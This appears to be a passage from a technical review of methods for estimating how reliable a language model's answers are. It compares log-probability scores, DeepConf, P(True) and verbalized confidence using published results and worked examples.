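Dividing by a neutral probability is less useful for detecting errors, which requires comparing scores across different questions. Suppose a model answers "yes" to one question with a probability of 0.99, where the neutral probability is 0.5. It answers another with a rare surname that has a probability of 0.3 and a neutral probability of 0.00001. The ratio is about 2 for the near-certain "yes" and 30,000 for the doubtful surname. Agnimo and colleagues tested two scores built on the same comparison, and both often ranked near the bottom of the 46. The method also needs an interface that returns probabilities for text the user supplies, not only for text the model writes.

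For free-form answers, the easiest precaution is to ask for a short reply in a standard form, such as a name or date alone, so that the probability is split among fewer wordings.

### Length and filler words

Evidence is mixed on whether dividing an answer's log-likelihood by its number of tokens, to offset the penalty on long answers, improves the score. Duan, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Shifting Attention to Relevance*, averaged negative log-likelihoods over five sampled answers per question and found that dividing by length lowered AUROC from 0.675 to 0.644. Aichberger, Schweighofer and Hochreiter (2024), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs*, made the same comparison with ten samples, newer models and different questions, and found that dividing by length raised AUROC from 0.677 to 0.689.

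One reason for the disagreement may be that length sometimes helps predict hallucination, and normalising by length removes that information. In one of the benchmarks that Agnimo and colleagues used, a response counts as hallucinated if any part of it lacks support in a supplied document, so longer responses have more room for an unsupported claim. For Llama-2-13B, the share of hallucinated responses rose from 27% in the shortest fifth to 85% in the longest. Token count alone gave an AUROC of 0.75, better than any of the uncertainty scores for that model.

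The same benchmark casts doubt on Dong's recommendation to use the average log-probability as a measure of how well an answer rests on retrieved documents. Dong's evidence is a tutorial demonstration with three scenarios and a fictional knowledge base, in which the score is highest when retrieval has found the right text. On real responses with human labels, Agnimo and colleagues found that likelihood was informative for Mistral-7B at every length, with AUROC between 0.64 and 0.75, but near or below chance for both Llama models. They measured the likelihood of the whole answer instead of the average, but the two should rank answers similarly within groups of similar length. A team that wants a grounding score should therefore test it on its own model first.

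Averaging also gives every token the same weight, however much it contributes to the meaning. Duan and colleagues give the example of a model that is asked for the ratio of an object's mass to its volume and replies "density of an object". Only "density" answers the question, yet "of" can account for most of the measured uncertainty.

To find out how common this is, the researchers removed each token from an answer in turn and had a separate model rate how similar the shortened text was to the original, from 0 to 1. A token's relevance is 1 minus that similarity. In answers by OPT-13B, an older open-weight model, most tokens had low relevance, and together they accounted for most of the uncertainty. This was partly because the researchers added up the uncertainty in each relevance group instead of averaging it, so the large number of low-relevance tokens raised that group's total.

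Their repair, TokenSAR, weights each token by its relevance:

TokenSAR = −(r₁ log p₁ + r₂ log p₂ + … + r_T log p_T)

where the relevance weights r add up to 1. Suppose the four tokens of "density of an object" have weights of 0.7, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.2. If their probabilities are 0.95, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.8, the doubt falls on "of" and TokenSAR is 0.12. Swapping the probabilities of "density" and "of" moves the doubt to the word that matters, and TokenSAR rises to 0.54. Likelihood, perplexity and the lowest token probability are identical in the two cases, and they are also the same as for the four-token answer in the first table.

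The full method, SAR, adds a comparison between several sampled answers. It increases the probability of each answer s according to how similar the other answers are to it:

uncertainty of s = −log(P(s) + (1/t) × Σ similarity(s, s′) × P(s′))

where the sum runs over the other samples s′, and SAR is the average over all samples. In the full version, P comes from TokenSAR instead of the raw likelihood. Duan and colleagues set t to 0.001, which multiplies the support from other answers by a thousand, so the result depends mainly on agreement between samples.

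They tested the parts separately on four chat models with up to 33 billion parameters and two sets of questions, with five samples per question. These are the average AUROC values:

| Score | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Negative log-likelihood, length-normalised | 0.644 |
| Negative log-likelihood | 0.675 |
| TokenSAR | 0.678 |
| Sentence comparison only | 0.727 |
| SAR (both parts) | 0.724 |

TokenSAR beats plain averaging by 0.034, so relevance weights reduce the error caused by filler. But it beats the unweighted sum by only 0.003, and adding it to the sentence comparison slightly lowers the result. Every score in the table used the same five samples, so nearly all of SAR's advantage comes from comparing the meanings of those samples. On an older model, OPT-30B, combining the two parts improved the result, from 0.723 separately to 0.748 together. For a developer with one answer and its log-probabilities,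 the relevance model adds work for a gain over the unweighted sum that is hard to distinguish from zero.

### The likelihood of the greedy answer

Aichberger and colleagues argue for dropping the refinements and using the plain likelihood, provided that it belongs to the right answer. Their score, G-NLL, is the negative log-likelihood of the answer the model writes when it takes the likeliest token at every step:

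G-NLL = −Σₜ log(maximum probability at step t)

The argument starts from scoring rules, which grade a probabilistic prediction against the actual outcome. The logarithmic rule leads to entropy over all the answers a model could write. Nobody can list all those answers, so researchers estimate the entropy from a handful of samples. Under the zero-one rule, a prediction scores only if its most likely outcome occurs. The corresponding uncertainty is 1 − P(y\*), where y\* is the model's most likely answer. Estimating it requires finding only that answer.

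The derivation also has a second term, for the chance that a different model, equally consistent with the training data, would favour another answer. Like most earlier work, G-NLL omits this term because nobody can compute it for models of this size. The score therefore measures how strongly the model favours its own answer, so a wrong answer that it has learned to give with high probability will still be scored as reliable.

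*Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) notes that finding the likeliest answer exactly is also infeasible. Greedy decoding can miss it. Suppose a reply starts with "The" with probability 0.6, but no full continuation after "The" has a probability above 0.4. The greedy answer then has a likelihood of at most 0.24. If the reply starts with "Paris" with probability 0.4 and then stops with probability 0.95, "Paris" is the likeliest answer, at 0.38. In simulations with a vocabulary of 20 tokens and answers of 4 tokens, Aichberger and colleagues found that greedy decoding usually came close to the true maximum, while entropy estimates still varied considerably after several samples.

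They then compared G-NLL with five entropy measures that each used ten sampled answers. The test covered six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and three sets of questions: trivia, elementary arithmetic and Google search queries. G-NLL, which uses only one greedy answer, had an average AUROC of 0.721, against 0.707 for the best entropy measure, and came first in 13 of 18 comparisons.

The lead of 0.014 is small compared with the effect of the marking method. For short answers, G-NLL averaged 0.83 when the researchers judged correctness by word overlap with a reference, and 0.72 when a language model judged the same answers. For full-sentence answers it averaged 0.62, so it would often rank a wrong answer above a right one. This is consistent with the problems with wording and filler, which grow as answers get longer.

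G-NLL also came second or worse in all three comparisons on the 70-billion-parameter instruction-tuned Llama, the model in the study most like a commercial assistant. In two of them it trailed the top method by 0.01 or less, which could easily be chance, but on full sentences it scored 0.562 and the top method scored 0.600.

On trivia questions, the likelihood of a greedy answer separated right answers from wrong ones much better than the likelihood of one randomly sampled answer, which depends partly on the wording the model happened to draw. Beam search, which follows several candidate answers at once and keeps the likeliest, added little. An application that samples its replies can request one extra answer at a temperature of 0, if the API allows that setting, and use its likelihood as the score. Because this score describes the greedy answer, the program should check that the reply shown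 to the user gives the same answer.

Agnimo and colleagues provide a partly independent test, since their likelihood score used greedy answers on three of their four benchmarks. That score was among the seven with the highest average AUROC, but its rank varied widely between benchmarks and models. Two more complex scores had steadier ranks. Claim-conditioned probability uses a language-inference model to check whether the most likely alternatives to each token would contradict it, and CocoaMSP multiplies the likelihood score by a measure of disagreement among ten samples. Both ranked answers in much the same order as plain likelihood, with average rank correlations of at least 0.78. A developer with access to log-probabilities can reasonably start with the likelihood of a short greedy answer and switch to a more complex score only if it does better on labelled examples from the same task.

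## How post-training and reasoning change what token probabilities mean

The scores computed from a single answer's tokens all treat a low probability as a sign of doubt. In current commercial models, that link is weakened by post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into a useful assistant, and by the long reasoning that models often write before they answer. If providers returned log-probabilities for the final answers of their newest reasoning models, users would probably gain less than they expect, mainly because of the reasoning.

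### Calibration before and after post-training

OpenAI published an early demonstration of the first effect in 2023, when it released GPT-4. It took multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, grouped the options A to D by the probability GPT-4 gave them, and plotted each group's probability against the share of its options that were correct. The two roughly matched before post-training, but much less well afterward.

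Calibration also differed widely between models. In *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023), GPT-4 gave an average probability of 0.96 to a group of its answers to US medical licensing questions, and 93% of them were right. Only 55% of GPT-3.5's answers with a similar probability were right.

A simple example shows why post-training can have this effect. Suppose a type of question has two possible answers, and the one the model favours is right 60% of the time. In the first stage of training, the penalty is the negative log-probability of the correct text. A model that gives its favoured answer a probability of 0.7 has an average penalty of 0.696, and lowering the probability to 0.6 cuts the penalty to 0.673, the minimum. This stage therefore pushes the probability towards the true frequency.

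Now suppose that post-training gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong one. If the model gives its favoured answer with probability q, its average reward is

0.6q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.2q

which is highest at q = 1. This training pushes the model towards certainty in an answer that is wrong 40% of the time.

### Calibration over meanings

OpenAI's plots cover single-letter answers. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) tested whether calibration extends to the meaning of free-form answers. They sampled 50 answers to each question at temperature 1, grouped those with the same meaning, and took the largest group's share as the model's confidence. If 35 of the 50 answers mean "Paris", the confidence is 0.7. If the model is semantically calibrated, the largest group is right on about 70% of the questions where the confidence is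 0.7.

They ran more than 650 of these evaluations on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using trivia, difficult factual questions and two sets of maths problems. The table shows the general pattern. "Base" means a model before post-training, and the last column covers only the maths problems.

| Model | Answers directly | Reasons first |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Well calibrated in nearly all tests | Underconfident |
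| Post-trained | Often overconfident | Underconfident on school problems, overconfident on mostly competition-level ones |

Three versions of one Mistral model help narrow down the cause. The base model and a version trained to imitate example answers were both better calibrated than a third version, which was also trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO trains a model to favour the preferred answer in each of many pairs. Unlike the other two kinds of training, it does not directly penalise poor probability estimates.

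According to Nakkiran and colleagues, a base model should be calibrated when it can predict from the question alone how its answers will be distributed over meanings. They tested this by training a small add-on to predict that distribution for several Qwen2.5 models. The models whose add-ons predicted well were also better calibrated. Reasoning breaks the condition because, on a hard problem, the model can't predict its answer from the question alone before working it out.

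The underconfidence in the table comes from measuring confidence as the share of paths that agree. Suppose 30 of 50 paths for a school maths problem reach the right answer and the other 20 reach various wrong ones. Confidence is 0.6, but if the most common answer is right on nearly every problem of this kind, accuracy is close to 1.

This form of confidence comes from counting answers, so it doesn't require log-probabilities. It also has the limit that the Great Wall example showed. Nakkiran and colleagues expect their explanation to fail on questions about common misconceptions, where the usual answer in the training text is wrong.

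Post-training does not always harm calibration. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that Qwen3 models had lower calibration error and higher AUROC after post-training, across model sizes and for all three confidence estimation methods it compares. Other results may conflict with this one because they used different measures and tasks. Knowing that a model was post-trained is not enough to tell whether its probabilities are too high.

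Post-training can greatly worsen calibration, but the damage can be repaired. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) reports an expected calibration error of 21.2% for GPT-4o, which fell to 7.0% after an adjustment based on the confidence of Gemma-3-12B, a much smaller base model. The same method cut the error of a Llama model trained with DPO from 25.2% to 5.4%. Developers who control the training can also fine-tune the model for calibration. In *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025), this produced the lowest error of the methods compared, while DPO produced the worst calibration.

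### The answer's probability after reasoning

Reasoning causes a problem that recalibration can't solve. Suppose a model works through the same question many times. Of its reasoning paths, 60% end in answer A and 40% in answer B, and each path then writes its own answer with a probability of 0.99. A user who receives A sees 0.99, and a user who receives B also sees 0.99. If the remaining 0.01 always goes to the other answer, the chance of A over all paths is

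P(A | question) = Σ P(path | question) × P(A | question, path) = 0.6 × 0.99 + 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.598

where the sum runs over the paths. An API that returned log-probabilities for the final answer would give only the last factor, P(A | question, path), for the one path the model happened to take.

Repeated runs reveal the split. Three runs would all reach the same answer and hide the split 28% of the time, but ten runs would do so less than 1% of the time.

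Token probabilities within the reasoning might reveal the model's uncertainty in a single run. If reasoning paths diverge where the model decides whether to count both ends of an interval, and it gives "including" a probability of 0.6 and "excluding" 0.4, the uncertainty is visible at that token. That token is hard to find among thousands of others, because at most of them a different choice would only have changed the wording. Adding up the log-probabilities of the whole path doesn't help, because the total mostly measures how many ways the reasoning could have been phrased.

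*The Cost of Reasoning* (Welch, Konuk and Smith, 2026) reports this effect in models that answer questions about images. In one example, the correct measurement is 2 inches, but the model answers 3 inches. Its confidence in the wrong answer rises as the reasoning approaches that conclusion, and ends up higher than when the model answers without reasoning.

One study tested open-weight models with 4 to 32 billion parameters on four sets of questions. Without reasoning, scores based on the answer's token probabilities, such as likelihood and perplexity, were often the best at ranking right answers above wrong ones. When the same models reasoned first, those scores ranked answers worse, even where accuracy improved. The decline was larger for a model trained to reason than for one prompted to do so. Agreement among ten sampled answers remained reliable throughout. Longer reasoning was associated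 with lower confidence on average, so length does not explain the inflated probabilities.

Sampling several answers doesn't help if the score still averages their log-probabilities. In the 60:40 example, the average negative log-probability of the final answers is 0.01 nats however the reasoning paths split, while the entropy of the split is 0.67 nats. Welch and colleagues tested such an average, and it also performed worse with reasoning. Images may make the problem worse, because reasoning can lead to a firm conclusion about a picture that remains ambiguous. The decline could therefore be smaller on text questions.

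Other evidence suggests that the answer is usually settled long before the model writes it. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) measured the probability of the eventual answer after each step of reasoning. For gpt-oss-20b on competition maths, this probability was mostly close to either its starting value or its final value, and in most reasoning paths a single sentence accounted for the jump between them. On average, that sentence came after 43% to 68% of the reasoning tokens for gpt-oss-20b, depending on the dataset, and after 13% to 23% for gemma-4-26B.

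*Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) found a similar pattern with five reasoning models on five benchmarks. Between 41% and 52% of the reasoning tokens came after the model's trial answer first matched its final one. The model's written answer therefore often restates a conclusion it reached hundreds or thousands of tokens earlier.

The answer's probability may still help to compare several reasoning paths for the same question. *PiCSAR* (2025) describes a method for choosing among such paths and tracks the log-probability of the final answer after each sentence. Across the models it studied, accuracy was higher when a larger share of sentences brought that value to a peak. This measurement requires the probability of a given answer at many points in the reasoning, not only at the end.

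### Deep Think with Confidence

*Deep Think with Confidence* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces DeepConf, the best-known method that uses probabilities from inside the reasoning. DeepConf is designed to improve majority voting, in which a model works through a question many times and the program returns the most common answer. It gives less weight to reasoning paths whose token probabilities suggest low confidence, or drops them.

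It starts with a confidence value for each token:

C = −(1/k) × (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_k)

where p₁ to p_k are the probabilities of the k likeliest tokens at that position. A higher value means more confidence, which is the reverse of what the minus sign might suggest. With k = 3, probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 give 3.08, because the two unlikely alternatives have large negative logarithms. Probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 give only 1.11.

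*Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that the formula does not use the probability of the token the model wrote. It needs a list of alternatives, and Fu and colleagues used 20. With a list of one, a more probable token would get a lower score, since a probability of 0.98 gives 0.02 and a probability of 0.4 gives 0.92.

The program then averages these values over a sliding window, typically of 2,048 tokens, because an average over a long path could hide one doubtful stretch. It can score the path by its lowest window, by the average of its lowest 10% of windows, or by its last 2,048 tokens. It keeps the best-scoring 10% or 90% of paths and weights each path's vote by its score. If six of the kept paths score 10 and end in A, and four score 16 and end in B, B wins by 64 to 60.

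A second version saves tokens by stopping weak paths early:

1. The model completes 16 paths, and the program records the lowest window of each.
2. The program sets a threshold that either the top 10% or the top 90% of those paths would pass.
3. The model starts further paths, and the program stops any path whose current window falls below the threshold.
4. Sampling ends when one answer holds 95% of the weighted vote, or after 512 paths.

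Fu and colleagues tested DeepConf on open-weight models, mostly with problems from recent maths competitions. The table shows percentage accuracy for three of the models on two contests, AIME and HMMT. The filtered vote scores each path by its end and keeps the top 10%. Early stopping uses the lowest window and the stricter threshold. The last column compares the token use of early stopping with that of a full vote of 512 paths.

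| Model and contest | One path | Majority of 512 | Filtered vote | Early stopping | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-8B, AIME 2025 | 76.9 | 82.3 | 87.4 | 86.4 | 69% |
| DeepSeek-8B, HMMT 2025 | 58.1 | 69.6 | 83.9 | 77.6 | 64% |
| Qwen3-32B, HMMT 2025 | 51.9 | 63.3 | 62.9 | 64.5 | 44% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, AIME 2025 | 91.8 | 97.0 | 99.9 | 97.9 | 85% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, HMMT 2025 | 78.9 | 92.9 | 88.9 | 92.0 | 76% |

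The HMMT set has 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points. Filtering raised DeepSeek-8B's score by 14.3 points, or about four problems, and lowered GPT-OSS-120B's by 4 points, or about one. The researchers averaged 64 repeated draws from a large pool of paths, which reduces the noise from sampling but not from having so few problems. They attribute losses like GPT-OSS-120B's to wrong paths with high confidence. On graduate-level science questions, filtering improved accuracy over majority voting by only 1.5 points for DeepSeek-8B and 0.3 for Qwen3-32B.

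The token savings also overstate what log-probabilities contribute. The comparison vote always ran all 512 paths, while DeepConf stopped as soon as the answers agreed strongly enough. A program that sees only text can also stop early this way, counting each vote equally.

### Later tests and the effect of length

Results from 2026 are mixed. *Inference Time Optimization with Confidence Dynamics* (2026) introduces a method that also uses changes in confidence along a path. Averaged over the paper's models and datasets, the method's accuracy was 5.4% higher than with majority voting, 4.8% higher than with DeepConf's whole-path average and 1.7% higher than with DeepConf's end-of-path score. These figures imply that DeepConf improved on majority voting by nearly 4% with its end-of-path score but by less than 1% with its whole-path average.

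*Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) tested DeepConf's scores with 128 paths per question. The scores barely changed the result of majority voting unless only the top 10% of paths voted, which left about 13 votes. The researchers think the method may need more paths, since a tenth of 512 leaves about 51.

DeepConf did little for software agents that carry out tasks on websites. In *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents* (2026), DeepConf's best version completed 43.8% of tasks on one benchmark, compared with 43.2% for majority voting. A measure of how the votes were divided helped more, and it works with any API.

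The most direct criticism comes from Mallappa (2026), in *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?*. A small reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters attempted each of 500 maths problems 16 times. Mallappa then measured how well different scores ranked right paths above wrong ones for the same problem. These are the AUROC values:

| Score | Competition maths (MATH500) | School maths (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|
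| DeepConf, lowest window | 0.585 | 0.625 |
| Length, shortest first | 0.715 | 0.636 |
| DeepConf after removing the effect of length | 0.486 | 0.520 |

Shorter paths were more often right, and DeepConf's score mainly reflected length. The lowest point of a fluctuating series tends to fall as the series gets longer, and averaging over a window doesn't prevent this if the series drifts slowly. Mallappa tested this explanation by measuring how the lowest window average changed within single paths as they grew from 2,048 to 6,144 tokens. On MATH500 it fell by 0.74. It fell by only 0.15 when the tokens of the same paths were shuffled, which removed the slow drift but kept every value.

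Early stopping based on confidence did no better than running fewer paths. On MATH500, with half the compute of a full vote, running fewer paths gave 90.0% accuracy and the best confidence-based rule gave 88.4%. On GSM8K, all these methods were within 0.6 percentage points of each other.

The conditions in this test were quite different from those behind DeepConf's best results. Many paths were shorter than the 2,048-token window, including 75% of those on GSM8K that reached an answer, so their lowest-window confidence was just the average over the whole path. Only 31 of the MATH500 problems had both right and wrong answers to compare. The result therefore doesn't refute DeepConf's gains on harder contests, but it shows that studies of confidence inside reasoning should compare confidence with length. Users can measure length without log-probabilities if the provider reports how many reasoning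 tokens it billed.

Some of the confidence signal is also visible in the words. Mallappa found that confidence dropped sharply at words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively" and recovered over about 50 tokens. On GSM8K, wrong reasoning paths contained slightly more of these words than correct ones, 7.7 per thousand tokens compared with 6.9. A user who can read the reasoning could count them, but with such a small difference, the count would be weak evidence about any one answer.

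### Final-answer and reasoning probabilities

A provider can withhold log-probabilities for the final answer, the hidden reasoning, or both. When reasoning is switched on, the evidence suggests that losing the reasoning log-probabilities matters more. The final answer's probability mostly measures whether the answer follows from a conclusion the model has already reached. Probabilities from the reasoning cover the stage when the model could still have reached a different conclusion, and using them improved accuracy considerably in some maths tests.

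It is still uncertain how much larger the loss is. DeepConf's gains over voting range from nothing to several problems in a contest, and the tests mostly involve choosing among many reasoning paths for one question. A user deciding which of a thousand answers to check needs scores that can be compared across questions, and better voting does not show that DeepConf's scores can be. Commercial API providers would also have to change what they disclose before users could get these scores. Listing the 20 most likely tokens at every step would reveal much of the hidden reasoning, but a provider could return only the window averages.

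When reasoning is off, as OpenAI's API requires for log-probabilities, the answer's probability keeps its ordinary meaning as long as the answer comes first. If the prompt asks for an explanation before the label, the problem returns, because the label's probability then depends on the explanation. Asking for the label first avoids this, but the model may be less accurate when it doesn't work through the question beforehand, which a developer can check on labelled examples.

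## Asking the model how confident it is

Once a model has reasoned its way to an answer, the probabilities of the answer's tokens are weak evidence of whether it is right. A developer can instead ask the model, in a follow-up question, how likely the answer is to be correct. One method, P(True), uses the probability of the word "True" or "Yes" in the reply, so it needs log-probabilities. The other, verbalized confidence, uses a number or phrase that the model writes, so it works with any API.

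### P(True) and verbalized confidence

P(True) comes from *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), by Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues. The model first answers the question. A second request then shows it the question and the answer, and asks whether the answer is true. Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, ask for "Yes" or "No" and compute

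P(True) = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No))

If "Yes" has a probability of 0.72, "No" has 0.18 and other tokens share the remaining 0.10, the score is 0.72 / (0.72 + 0.18) = 0.80. The score applies to the answer as a whole, so it doesn't split probability between different wordings of the same answer, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris", as likelihood does.

A model can also judge one answer most likely to be true while being more likely to write another. Wang and Stengel-Eskin had the open-weight model Qwen3-8B propose ten answers to each of 1,000 trivia questions. The answer it was most likely to write had the highest P(True) for only 592 of the questions.

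To get verbalized confidence, the developer can send almost the same second request: "Here is a question and a proposed answer. How likely is the answer to be correct? Reply with a percentage only." Given the question "What is the capital of Australia?" and the answer "Canberra", a model might reply "95%", which the developer records as 0.95.

When a model states its confidence as a number, it may have been almost as likely to write a different one. Suppose it gives "95" a probability of 0.5, "90" 0.3 and "60" 0.2. The average is 86.5%, but a user who asks once and sees only the text is most likely to get 95%.

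When log-probabilities are available, the plain likelihood of a short answer is sometimes a better guide to its correctness than P(True). Wang and Stengel-Eskin compared the two on four small open-weight models and two commercial ones. P(True) ranked answers clearly better only for Llama-3.2-3B, with an AUROC of 0.826 against 0.764. For GPT-4.1 on difficult factual questions, its AUROC was 0.644, against 0.800 for likelihood. The second request that P(True) requires is more likely to be worthwhile for longer answers, where differences in wording and length make likelihood less reliable.

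Results on trivia may not carry over to other tasks. In *OpenHalDet*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran 16 detectors on 17 datasets that included summaries, program code and calls to software tools. They found that how useful self-reported confidence was varied strongly with the task and the model.

### Ways of asking for a number

The request can take several forms, and most ask for the answer and the confidence together. Wang and Zhang tested four forms with GPT-5-mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and two Qwen3 models. They used 500 questions from each of three datasets: trivia, questions that require combining several facts (HotpotQA), and questions within a conversation (CoQA). The models always reasoned in writing before answering. The example replies below are invented, and the scores are averages over all models and datasets.

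| Form | Example reply | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number straight after the answer | "Canberra, 95%" | Not tested | Not tested |
| Number after reasoning | "Sydney is larger, but parliament sits in Canberra. Canberra, 95%" | 0.722 | 0.235 |
| Several candidates, each with a probability | "Canberra 0.90, Sydney 0.20" | 0.746 | 0.210 |
| Full distribution that sums to 1 | "Canberra 0.85, Sydney 0.10, Melbourne 0.02, none of these 0.03" | 0.771 | 0.141 |
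| Hedging phrase | "I'm fairly sure it's Canberra", mapped to 0.8 | 0.698 | 0.254 |

Average accuracy was between 68.8% and 69.7% for all four forms, so the differences between them come almost entirely from the confidence scores. The full distribution had a higher AUROC than the single number in 11 of the 12 model-dataset combinations. Asking for a distribution makes the model take rival answers into account, and "none of these" lets it assign probability to answers it hasn't listed.

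Asking for a full distribution helped most where the model was often wrong. Qwen3-4B got only about a quarter of the HotpotQA questions right, and its calibration error fell from 0.643 with a single number to 0.198 with a distribution. For GPT-5-mini on CoQA, the error rose from 0.010 to 0.103. The model was right about 94% of the time, so it could not have been overconfident by that much on average. It must mostly have been underconfident, perhaps because it gave too much probability to alternatives.

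Hedging phrases have to be converted into numbers. A developer can use values that people have assigned to each phrase, learn the values from labelled answers, or have another model interpret the phrase in context. "I am not very sure" might become 0.3. The phrases depend partly on the style a model learned in training, which may be why this form did worst. Asking only once, in any form, missed much of the available signal. When Wang and Zhang asked for a single number five times and averaged the confidence given to each answer, AUROC rose from 0.722 to 0.808.

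### Early results and later checks

Interest in stated confidence grew partly because post-training had made token probabilities less reliable. In *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023), Tian, Mitchell and colleagues asked post-trained models to state their confidence and found that, for some of them, the stated values were better calibrated than the token probabilities. The method of requesting several guesses, with a probability for each, comes from this paper.

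Tests on newer models give that finding little support. Wang and Stengel-Eskin used the same kind of prompt, asking for ten guesses, and compared the stated probabilities with the likelihood of the answer. The stated probabilities had a clearly lower calibration error for only one of the six models, Llama-3.2-3B (0.146 against 0.243). For Gemini 2.5 Flash, their error was 0.535, against 0.098 for likelihood. Likelihood also ranked the answers better on all six models. The test used short answers, which suit likelihood, and asking for ten guesses may have made the stated values worse. Even so, a developer shouldn't assume that the 2023 result applies to a current model.

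Xiong, Hu and colleagues reported less favourable results in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (2024). They tried various prompts, sampled several replies to each, and tested rules for combining the results. Models were usually overconfident, and their stated confidence values clustered around a few round numbers.

*SteerConf* (Zhou, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports how well GPT-4's stated confidence matched its accuracy on school maths problems from GSM8K. The calibration error was 0.535 when the model answered without written reasoning and 0.065 with it. The error fell because the model got most of the problems right when it used written reasoning, so its high confidence was closer to the truth. It was still almost equally confident in its right and wrong answers, with an AUROC of 0.520 without reasoning and 0.521 with it, barely above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

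### Stated confidence in reasoning models

Models trained to reason seem to judge their answers better, and not only because they are more accurate. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six reasoning models with counterparts that don't reason at length, all with about 32 billion parameters. The researchers gave each model 1,000 questions from each of six datasets, two of factual questions and four of harder multiple-choice problems.

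Each model worked out an answer, assessed its confidence, and chose one of ten bands from "Almost no chance (0–0.1)" to "Almost certain (0.9–1.0)". The reasoning models were better calibrated than the non-reasoning models in 33 of 36 comparisons. Two of the six reasoning models, QwQ and Qwen3 in its thinking mode, have identical figures in every column of the main tables. This is probably a copying error, so the 33 may include some results twice.

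The clearest evidence comes from factual questions, where reasoning did little to improve accuracy. On one of these datasets, the reasoning version of GLM-4 answered 57% of questions correctly, compared with 64% for the ordinary version. The reasoning version still had a lower calibration error (0.209 against 0.246) and a higher AUROC (0.721 against 0.643).

Reasoning makes an answer's token probabilities less informative, but it can still improve the model's stated confidence, because the model generates that number from context that includes any doubts expressed in the reasoning.

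To see how this happens, Yoon and colleagues stopped the reasoning at successive points and asked for an answer and a confidence level. In one example the answer was "Cleisthenes" at every point. Confidence rose when the reasoning mentioned that Cleisthenes had created the council of 500, fell when Pericles came up as an alternative, and rose again when Pericles was ruled out. Across questions, calibration improved steadily as the reasoning went on, but the ordinary models showed no such trend.

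Much of the benefit came from considering alternatives and revisiting earlier steps. Calibration dropped when the researchers removed these parts from the reasoning. Telling a model to reason about its own confidence helped only a little. Ordinary models also improved when the prompt included examples of this slower style of reasoning.

Even the better confidence scores are sometimes not good enough to use. On SuperGPQA questions outside maths, Qwen2.5 had an AUROC of 0.522, and a reasoning model built on it had 0.537. A developer could hardly pick out wrong answers with either. The study also covers only open-weight models from 2025 or earlier, but GPT-5-mini fits the same pattern in Wang and Zhang's test. When it gave its confidence as a number after reasoning, it had the best average AUROC and calibration error of the four models. It was also the most accurate, which by itself makes high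 confidence look better calibrated.

### Why bunched values limit ranking

Qwen2.5 put more than 80% of its trivia answers in two of Yoon and colleagues' ten confidence bands, those centred on 85% and 95%. The reasoning model built on it used a wider range but rarely went below 55%. Even if the stated values are right on average, a threshold cannot separate answers that have the same score.

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, gets 700 right, and states either 95% or 85% each time.

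| | Right answers | Wrong answers | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated 95% | 630 | 180 | 78% |
| Stated 85% | 70 | 120 | 37% |

A user who accepts only answers that the model gives 95% confidence gets 78% accuracy. No other threshold does better, so someone who needs 90% accuracy can't get it by filtering on the score. Recalibration wouldn't help, because answers that share a score would still share one afterward.

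Ties also put a ceiling on AUROC. If a fraction t of the pairs made up of one right and one wrong answer have equal scores, then

AUROC ≤ 1 − t/2

because each tie counts as half. Here 58% of the pairs are tied, so AUROC could not exceed 0.71 even if every other pair were in the right order. The actual value is 0.65.

A good AUROC can also come from a difference between two confidence bands that has little to do with judging truth. Yoon and colleagues noticed that ordinary models tended to give 95% confidence when the answer they had worked out was among the listed options. When it wasn't, they picked the closest option and gave 85%. The missing answer was a hint that something was wrong, and this helped GLM-4 get a higher AUROC than its reasoning version on the two sets of maths questions. Models don't get this hint in applications with open questions.

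P(True) can take any value between 0 and 1, but its values also cluster. For Qwen3-8B on trivia, Wang and Stengel-Eskin found that the two questions in a third of pairs had exactly the same P(True), and many scores were at the top of the scale. To accept a useful share of the right answers, a developer would also have had to accept 24% of the wrong ones.

### Dividing by confidence in the alternatives

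Wang and Stengel-Eskin suggest that some of this overconfidence comes from suggestibility. A model that knows little about a subject may accept a claim partly because the prompt contains it. In their example, a model that doesn't know who Kang Ji-hwan is might give 60% confidence to the claim that he was born in 1980, and 60% again when asked separately about 1990. The two claims can't both be true, so at least one figure is too high.

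Their method, Distractor-Normalized Coherence (DiNCo), uses these contradictions to correct the score. The model produces several alternatives to its answer and rates each one in a separate request. The program then divides its confidence in the answer by the total:

normalised confidence = c₀ / max(1, c₀ + Σᵢ cᵢ × uᵢ × dᵢ)

where c₀ is the confidence in the main answer and cᵢ is the confidence in alternative i. If the model gives 60% to each of three birth years, the total is 1.8 and the normalised confidence is 0.33. If it gives 95% to one year and 2% to each of two others, the total is 0.99. The formula replaces this with 1, so the confidence stays at 0.95.

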